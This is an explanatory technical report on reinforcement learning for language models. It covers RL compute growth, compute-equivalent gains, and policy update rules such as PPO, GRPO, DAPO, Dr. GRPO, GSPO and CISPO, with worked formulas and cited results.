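# How far better reinforcement learning algorithms can extend the scaling of language models

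## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning, and why its compute growth must slow

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train them in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful behaviour more likely.

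Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress by multiplying the compute they use for reinforcement learning (RL). Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could increase RL compute quickly because they started from very little. But once RL takes up a large part of a training run, its compute can grow only as fast as the run's total compute. Further fast progress from RL would then have to come from another source, most obviously algorithms that learn more from each unit of compute.

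### Pre-training and the turn to RL

Pre-training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the average of $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the surprise at each actual token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Every token supplies a correction, so the training signal is dense. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. He describes pre-training as the source of a model's latent capabilities, and RL as one of several ways to draw them out.

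Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, writes that from 2018 to 2023 developers improved models mainly by doing more pre-training, which OpenAI scaled by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The emphasis then moved to post-training, which is everything after pre-training, including RL. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3. However, Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly a measurement artifact, and the curve is based on little held-out data. The industry analysts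 Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reach a similar view on different grounds, attributing the major recent gains to the growth of RL compute.

RL does not replace pre-training, because it can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which uses chess to study how to split limited compute between the two stages, cites a theoretical result that whether post-training can succeed depends on how much probability the pre-trained model already gives to good responses. RL can also start before pre-training ends. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how early it can usefully begin by training a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and trying RL on mathematics problems at checkpoints saved along the way.

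### The training loop

RL training repeats one cycle, many times over.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a pool of tasks, such as mathematics problems or bugs in a code repository.
2. Copies of the current model write several rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning and any tool calls. The model samples its tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
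3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. Where a program can compute the score, by checking a final answer or running tests on a piece of code, researchers speak of a verifiable reward.
4. The training program subtracts a baseline from each reward, usually the average reward of the rollouts on the same prompt. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. An update to the weights raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.
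6. The program copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

The software follows this outline closely. *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with Snowflake Arctic RL Unified Backend*, a vendor guide by Priya Joseph, describes a system in which the work on graphics processors (GPUs) consists of five commands: generate the rollouts, compute the log-probabilities of their tokens, run the forward and backward passes, update the weights, and synchronise them with the generators. Ordinary processors handle the rewards and the bookkeeping.

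Step 5 is the policy gradient, "policy" being the RL term for the model's rule for choosing its next action. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a rollout of $T$ tokens, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token, $R$ for the reward and $b$ for the baseline. The direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

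where $J$ is the expected reward and the average runs over prompts and over the model's own rollouts. The sum points towards weights that would make this rollout more likely. The advantage in front of it decides whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how far.

Suppose one prompt has four rollouts, two correct and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. To see the effect on the model, suppose also that each answer is a single token and only two answers are possible, one right and one wrong. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the right answer, starting at $z = 0$, so that the model is right half the time. At that point, increasing $z$ raises the log-probability of the right answer at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the wrong answer at the same rate. Multiplying each rollout's advantage by its rate gives $0.5 \times 0.5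 = 0.25$ (for the wrong ones, both factors are negative), so the average gradient is 0.25. With a step size of 1, $z$ moves to 0.25 and the chance of a right answer rises from 50% to about 56%.

With $k$ correct rollouts out of $n$, the same calculation gives $k(n-k)/n^2$. One correct rollout in four gives about 0.19. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the result is zero. Every rollout's reward then equals the baseline, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however much compute the rollouts used.

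Real rollouts are much longer than one token, and the plain formula gives every token in a rollout the same credit. In a correct rollout of 10,000 tokens, each token receives +0.5, even those spent on a mistaken approach that the model later abandoned. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information about the whole attempt. Working out which steps affected the result is called the credit assignment problem.

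### Where the compute goes

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate rollouts, score them and update the weights. As a common rule of thumb, generation takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and the update takes about 6, because the update needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. By this estimate, updating once on a rollout takes three times as much compute as generating it.

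Generation takes fewer FLOP than the update but can take more chip time. A model generates tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating, whereas the update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. Generation takes more chip time if it uses less than a third as much of the chips' peak speed as the update does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, call RL "inference-heavy" for this reason and assume that it runs at 5–20% of peak speed, against 15–35% for pre-training. Their appendix gives 1–10% for RL, so these figures are rough assumptions. At the middle of each range, one FLOP of RL takes between two and five times as much chip time as one FLOP of pre-training, depending on which RL range is used. RL's reported share of compute can therefore differ considerably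 depending on whether a developer counts FLOP or GPU-hours.

Scoring an attempt can take almost no compute, as when a program compares a number with the right answer. It takes much more when each attempt needs a working computer environment. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that one run by the company Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. The run made more than 100 million attempts and used roughly 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated environments in which code can run safely) for training and grading. That is about four GPU-minutes and a dozen sandboxes per attempt.

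The training loop can waste compute in many ways, most obviously on prompts where every rollout gets the same score. Rollouts also differ in length, so chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest one ends. A simple implementation reprocesses the same prompt for every rollout. When prompts are thousands of tokens long, Joseph reports, these duplicates make up 80–95% of all tokens processed, though that figure comes from a company offering a remedy. A strictly on-policy method, which learns only from rollouts of the current model, discards each batch after one update. An off-policy method, which also learns from older rollouts, risks learning from behaviour the current model no longer shows. A faulty test can also reward a wrong answer, in which case the compute makes the model worse.

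Even when the training loop has none of these faults, compute still has to be divided among its parts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and examines how to choose the number of rollouts, their length, the number of update steps and the number of trainable parameters together. The total includes the compute used to evaluate rewards. More rollouts per prompt give a better estimate of the advantage but leave less compute for updates.

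### Why the growth must slow

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, worked out how long the rapid growth of RL compute could last. He started from an OpenAI chart about the company's first two generations of reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1 and released it about four months later. Meanwhile, the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

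If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so RL would gain on it by a factor of 250 a year. RL would catch up in about ten months if it started at a hundredth of that compute, or in about fifteen if it started at a thousandth. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total, and the next tenfold increase would take about twenty months instead of four.

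Each tenfold increase in RL compute also adds proportionally more to the total as RL's share of the training run grows. When RL makes up 1% of the run's compute, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total by 9%. When it makes up 10%, the same increase nearly doubles the total, and when it makes up half, the total becomes five and a half times as large.

That RL compute cannot exceed total compute is plain arithmetic. The date of the slowdown rests on several assumptions, and You was open about how thin the evidence for them was:

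- OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its compute axis, and he inferred that the axis shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 and still scores about 25% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model with that little compute in total would hardly manage it.
- OpenAI had not disclosed the absolute amount for either model. Two other developers' models had RL stages of at least $10^{23}$ FLOP, against more than $10^{26}$ for the largest training runs, so he put the gap at probably less than three orders of magnitude. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also written that every developer was still spending little on RL.
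- He took the pace of the step from o1 to o3 as one that might continue, which is an extrapolation from a single interval.

Josh You also gave reasons why progress might not track compute. Suitable problems could run out before the compute does, or RL might generalise poorly beyond mathematics and coding. A persistent need for side experiments could make each scale-up more expensive than the final run suggests. Conversely, most of the gain up to then may have come from better data or algorithms, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. This last possibility is hard to rule out because o3 combined a tenfold increase in compute with an unknown improvement in method, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

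By September 2025, Epoch AI had a firmer estimate of when this growth must slow. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024, and judges that post-training compute could not keep growing at the same pace for much more than another year. Developers might sustain the growth somewhat longer by shifting compute from other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a developer could free up compute for a larger RL run by cutting back on experiments. But it could do this only once, and it uses those experiments to find better algorithms.

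There is little public evidence on whether RL compute has now caught up with pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes RL as a small fraction of training cost in the period of o1 and o3. By contrast, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-tool maker Cursor, reports that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of compute to "additional training and RL" without separating the two. The largest developers disclose little, and OpenAI's figures of November 2026 give pre-training loss but not compute.

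### Effective compute and runway

Effective compute measures the contributions of hardware and algorithms on one scale. It is raw compute multiplied by the algorithm's efficiency relative to a fixed reference algorithm. An algorithm that needs a third of the reference algorithm's compute to reach the same result has an efficiency of 3. If raw RL compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency doubles each year, effective compute grows eightfold a year, so it increases tenfold sooner than raw compute does.

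A single efficiency factor can compare two training recipes only where the old one could reach the same performance with more compute. However, a recipe's performance may level off at a ceiling. If the new recipe has a higher ceiling, the old one cannot match its best performance with any amount of compute. A recipe that improves twice as fast toward the same ceiling saves compute but does not raise final performance.

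Runway is the period, or the amount of scaling, for which RL training can keep producing fast gains. Epoch's argument covers only the part of the runway that comes from RL compute growing faster than total training compute. Better algorithms can lengthen the runway by making RL training more efficient or by raising the maximum performance it can reach. A shortage of good tasks can end it even when more compute is available.

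## What a gain in training efficiency is worth

Once RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, progress can keep its earlier pace only if better algorithms make up the difference. The size of the improvement needed depends on how much compute it can replace. Some methods save a fixed share of the compute, while others change how much performance improves with additional compute.

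### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often express an improvement in method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with the old method and compute $C$, and measure its performance.
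2. Measure the performance of the new method with the same compute.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to reach the new method's performance.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Finding that multiple is the hard step, because it means running the old method at a larger scale or extrapolating to it. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and often could only find a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

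A gain measured on one task may not carry over to others. By the same paper's estimates, training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no benefit on many other language benchmarks. RL on mathematics problems could likewise produce a large gain in mathematics and a small one elsewhere.

The gain also depends on how much the old method benefits from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the scores of many models on many benchmarks into one capability scale, and model capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute:

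$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b.$$

If a new method raises $b$ by $\Delta b$, the compute-equivalent gain is $e^{\Delta b/k}$. Because $\Delta b$ is divided by $k$, the same improvement counts as more compute when the line is flatter. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ at 0.12 to 0.20 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. An improvement of 0.3 units is then a gain of about 4.5 with the steepest line and about 12 with the flattest. So a large compute-equivalent gain may mean that the new method is very good, or that extra compute did little for the old one.

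### Shift, slope and ceiling

A new method can move the curve of performance against log compute to the left, make it steeper, or raise the level where it flattens.

Shifting the scaling curve to the left reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the old method needs 10,000 times its present compute to reach some target, a method that is three times as efficient at every scale needs about 3,300 times that present compute. Removing waste has this effect if the wasted share is the same in small and large runs.

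A steeper slope saves more compute the further a developer scales. With twice the slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds as much performance as a hundredfold increase did before. Toby Ord reads OpenAI's curves as showing that a large gain from RL takes roughly 10,000 times the compute. With twice the slope, the same gain would take 100 times. In general, multiplying the slope by $m$ turns a scale-up of $F$ into $F^{1/m}$, so a slope 50% steeper reduces 10,000 to about 460.

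If a new method changes the slope of the scaling curve, its compute-equivalent gain depends on the amount of compute used. Suppose the new method's curve is twice as steep as the old one's, and the two cross at compute $C_0$. With $10\,C_0$, the new method matches the old one at $100\,C_0$, a gain of 10. With $100\,C_0$, it matches the old one at $10{,}000\,C_0$, a gain of 100. Below $C_0$, the new method performs worse than the old one.

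An RL algorithm might change the slope by limiting how long rollouts get. Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, and that rollouts get longer in proportion to the number of updates already made. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. A method that kept rollouts at a constant length, and taught the model as much with each update, would allow 100 times as many, which would double the slope. But harder tasks may need the longer reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of this gain a developer could achieve.

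The best evidence for a change of slope comes from pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loose performance target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that this kind of progress gives the largest multiplier to the models with the most compute. However, the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the size of the advantage at modern scale is an extrapolation.

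According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, nobody has published a comparable function for RL. The essay still argues that RL gains are rather likely to depend strongly on scale, partly because RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

A recipe with a higher ceiling can reach scores that the old recipe can't reach with any amount of compute, and at those scores the compute-equivalent gain is undefined (informally, infinite). Gains in speed help less as a model nears its ceiling. Suppose a recipe levels off when the model solves 60% of problems, and each doubling of compute halves the remaining distance. A fourfold gain in efficiency then takes a model from 40% to 55%, but takes a model already at 56% only to 59%. For this reason, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025)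 describes RL runs with a curve that has separate parameters for the ceiling and the speed of approach.

### Gains measured in months of scaling

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This assumes that an algorithmic gain is worth the same multiple of compute at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, if compute stops growing, capability eventually stagnates however good the algorithms become.

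If efficiency gains simply multiply raw compute, the old pace is very hard to keep. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* extrapolates from o1 and o3 to a pace of thousandfold growth in RL compute per year. If raw compute grows only fourfold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of $1{,}000/4 = 250$. That takes about five threefold gains every year, all multiplying in full ($3^5 = 243$), or a doubling of efficiency every six to seven weeks. These gains would have to be in addition to any algorithmic progress already under way, because the thousandfold figure counts only raw compute.

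Smaller gains still save time. If compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, a one-off gain of $g$ is worth $12 \log g / \log G$ months of growth:

| One-off gain | Months, at 1,000 times a year | Months, at 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 times | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 19.9 |
| 100 times | 8.0 | 39.9 |

A threefold gain improves the model by the same amount in both columns. It is worth more months in the second column because achieving the same improvement through additional compute alone now takes longer.

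The second column applies if RL keeps a fixed share of total training compute. A developer could instead hold pre-training constant and give all the new compute to RL. If the two start with equal compute, increasing RL compute tenfold requires only 5.5 times the total, which takes about 15 months instead of 20 if total compute grows fourfold a year. Tripling RL compute only doubles the total, which takes six months, so a threefold gain in RL efficiency saves six months in this case instead of 9.5.

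By contrast, when RL made up 1% of training compute, tripling it added 2% to the total, or about five days' growth in training compute. RL efficiency hardly mattered to the compute budget then, but it matters more as RL's share rises.

### Savings on part of the cost

Many improvements make only one part of RL training cheaper. If a part accounts for a share $s$ of the cost and becomes $r$ times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

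$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/r}.$$

Amdahl's law says that the gain from making one part of a process more efficient is limited by the share the other parts take up. Suppose that generating rollouts takes 70% of RL compute and a new method halves the compute needed for generation. The total falls from 100 units to 35 + 30 = 65, so RL becomes 1.54 times more efficient. Halving the compute for generation again raises this factor only to 2.1. Even if generation took no compute, the other 30 units would remain, so the factor could never exceed about 3.3.

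Generation can plausibly take 70% of the chip time in RL, but not 70% of the FLOP. The update takes about three times as many FLOP as generation, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the total, leaving out scoring. It takes 70% of the time if it performs a seventh as many FLOP per second as the update. Halving both the time and the FLOP used for generation therefore reduces RL's total GPU-hours by a factor of 1.54 but its total FLOP by a factor of only 1.14. A claim that a method makes RL "1.5 times more efficient" is hard to interpret without the unit.

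If RL takes half of a training run's compute, reducing RL compute by a factor of 1.54 reduces the run's total compute by a factor of 1.21.

### One-off gains and yearly rates

An experiment that compares two methods measures a one-off gain, but keeping up the old pace would take a 250-fold gain every year. If raw compute grows fourfold a year, a single threefold gain brings progress forward by 9.5 months, after which the next tenfold increase in effective compute again takes twenty months. If developers found a new threefold gain every year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and a tenfold increase would take about eleven months. After three years, effective compute would have grown about 190-fold with the single gain and about 1,700-fold with yearly gains.

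The switch to reasoning models is an example of a one-off gain, since a developer whose models already reason at length cannot make it again. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o in mathematics and science to a new kind of training, because o1 did not use much more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made answers more expensive to generate.

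A change of slope can make one discovery look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network is active for each token. They keep the design fixed while compute grows exponentially. Algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at about 2 times that of ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero. All of the apparent 63% comes from rising compute, so a forecast that assumed the same rate when compute was growing more slowly would be too high.

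### Why separate gains often do not multiply

Several improvements combined can yield less than the product of their separate gains, so multiplying the gains reported in many papers, which can quickly produce a number like 250, may overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains multiply in pre-training. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. For four components that differ between a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one, the separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with all four reverted. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. These measured gains come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the first comparison, which makes the shortfall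 much smaller, and 5.9 for the second, but both are still below the corresponding products.

The suggested explanation is that the parts of a modern design work best together. Putting one old part into a modern model then hurts performance more than that part did in an older model. An experiment that removes modern parts one at a time would therefore overstate how much each contributed.

The gains from different RL methods may also overlap because the methods remove the same waste. Suppose half of all rollouts come from prompts on which every attempt gets the same score. One method might drop those prompts in advance, and another might replace them with prompts of suitable difficulty. Either could double the share of useful rollouts, but using both would not increase it further.

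Multiplying the gains from two methods can also understate their combined gain when they cut different parts of the cost. In the example where generation accounts for 70% of the cost, halving that part gives a gain of 1.54, and halving the remaining 30% gives 1.18. The product is 1.81, but doing both halves the whole cost, for a gain of 2.

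## Experiments on the policy update rule

The update rule determines how strongly each token of a scored rollout changes the model's weights. A new rule may need only a few lines of code, and researchers have published many. Most modify PPO or GRPO. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe these two as the dominant methods in current training. They add that papers typically change a single component, which makes it hard to tell whether two methods differ in substance or only in framing.

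### The ratio and the clip

The plain policy gradient is valid only for rollouts generated by the current model. But chips generate rollouts most efficiently in large batches, so developers usually generate many at once, split them into mini-batches and update the weights after each one. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 rollouts. From the second update on, the model being trained differs from the one that generated the rollouts.

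The importance-sampling ratio measures the difference for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the rollout. If a token had a probability of 0.30 then and has 0.36 now, its ratio is 1.2. Multiplying each token's contribution by its ratio corrects, on average, for the change in the model. But large ratios make the update noisy, and repeated updates on the same rollouts can carry the model far from the behaviour that earned the reward.

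Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with this by clipping the ratio. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it.

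Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with very small networks, using 21 runs per setting. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while the same objective without clipping scored −0.39, largely because of one task where it did worse than random. The width of the clip mattered much less, with 0.1 scoring 0.76 and 0.3 scoring 0.70. On 49 Atari games, PPO's advantage over a more complicated method called ACER was mostly that it learned faster. PPO won on average reward over the whole of training (30 games to 18) but lost on reward at the end (19 to 28).

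PPO estimates advantages with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward from a partial rollout and is usually about as large as the language model. When the reward also comes from a learned model, PPO needs four models in memory at once, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the value model and compares $n$ rollouts on the same prompt instead:

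$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}.$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. GRPO then applies PPO's clip, averages over the $T_i$ tokens in each rollout, and averages over the rollouts:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

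The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO all leave it out.

### DAPO and the loss of diversity

When Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO, the model's rollouts on some prompts soon became nearly identical, which left little to learn from. They traced the problem to the upper clip limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Common tokens can therefore become nearly certain, while rare ones can barely gain probability.

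DAPO uses separate limits, $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.8$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 1.28$. It leaves the lower one alone because widening it would let training push rare tokens to zero. It also averages over all the tokens in the group at once:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big).$$

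The full recipe also changes the treatment of overlong rollouts and filters the prompts. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on 17,000 mathematics problems and added the changes one after another:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score (%) | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38 | 2 |
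| + gradual penalty for overlong rollouts | 41 | 3 |
| + average over tokens | 42 | 1 |
| + drop prompts where all rollouts score the same | 50 | 8 |

The asymmetric clip and the token average account for 3 of the 20 points, although adding the changes in a different order might have divided the gain differently. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. They warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large differences in results. They credit the token average mainly with making training more stable.

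DAPO also beat DeepSeek's published result with the same base model, 50 to 47, in half as many training steps. Comparing steps favors DAPO, because its filter discards some rollouts and each step must generate more of them, but Yu and colleagues found that this barely increased total training time.

### Dr. GRPO and the length of rollouts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified two biases that come from divisions in GRPO's update rule. The first comes from dividing by the length of the rollout. Each token in a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong rollout of 1,000 tokens. The reward for a correct rollout is divided in the same way, so training favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones.

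The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.24 if one rollout in 16 is correct and 0.5 if half are. In the single-token example, where $k$ correct rollouts out of $n$ gave a gradient of $k(n-k)/n^2$, the division replaces the gradient with its square root. The evenly split prompt's gradient is then about twice as large as the difficult prompt's, instead of about four times as large. Very easy prompts gain weight in the same way.

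Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes both divisions:

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big), \qquad \tilde A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R).$$

In practice, the code divides by a constant, such as the maximum length. Liu and colleagues also found division by response length in five popular open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula does not contain it. Some of the growth in response length that researchers had read as a sign of better reasoning may therefore have come from this bias.

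"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares Dr. GRPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on questions from the MATH dataset and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. The two reached similar accuracy, but rollouts lengthened less with Dr. GRPO, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. This saves compute without raising the final score. Dr. GRPO might also make the scaling curve steeper, but the run is too small to show that. The paper's best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 from a 7-billion-parameter model after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, comes from a whole training recipe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

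The effect on length may not carry over to other recipes. DAPO's average also weights every token in a group equally, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), an independent comparison, found longer responses with DAPO than with GRPO.

### GSPO and ratios for whole rollouts

Zheng, Liu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team objected to the token ratio itself in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). Importance sampling corrects a mismatch by averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each position in a rollout. The team argues that the ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long rollouts. They report that large models trained with GRPO can collapse, often permanently, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings did not help.

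Their method, GSPO, computes one ratio per rollout:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big).$$

The ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clipping now keeps or drops a whole rollout. An average over thousands of tokens stays very close to 1, so the limits are tight, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. The upper limit still allows a rollout of 1,000 tokens to become about 1.5 times as likely ($1.0004^{1000} \approx 1.49$).

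The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models. In a 48-layer Qwen model, one update changed about 10% of the experts that the same rollout activated, which made the token ratios jump. To train such models with GRPO, the team had to record which experts were active and reuse them when computing the ratios, which required extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without this workaround.

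Zheng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with GSPO and with GRPO, using four updates per batch, and tested on AIME 2024 and two coding benchmarks. They tuned GRPO's clip limits and used the workaround with it. GSPO scored higher for the same compute and number of prompts, even though it clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did. They show the gain as curves and don't report it as a multiple. Stability matters more than speed in runs where GRPO would have collapsed, because a collapsed run can't use its remaining compute.

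### CISPO and rare tokens

The Chinese developer MiniMax found a different fault, which is that clipping excludes important tokens from some updates. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, had low probabilities in its base model. The first update on a batch tended to raise these probabilities sharply, which pushed the tokens' ratios past the limit, so the tokens contributed nothing to the remaining updates. DAPO's higher limit helped less in MiniMax's setting, with 16 rounds of updates per batch.

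CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the token's gradient:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\,A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The "stop-gradient" sg means that the update treats the capped ratio as a fixed number, so CISPO is a plain policy gradient with truncated weights. If the probability of a token in a successful rollout has gone from 0.01 to 0.02, its ratio is 2. GRPO and DAPO give this token no gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 1.28 gives it a weight of 1.28. The truncation makes the gradient slightly biased, which MiniMax accepted to reduce noise.

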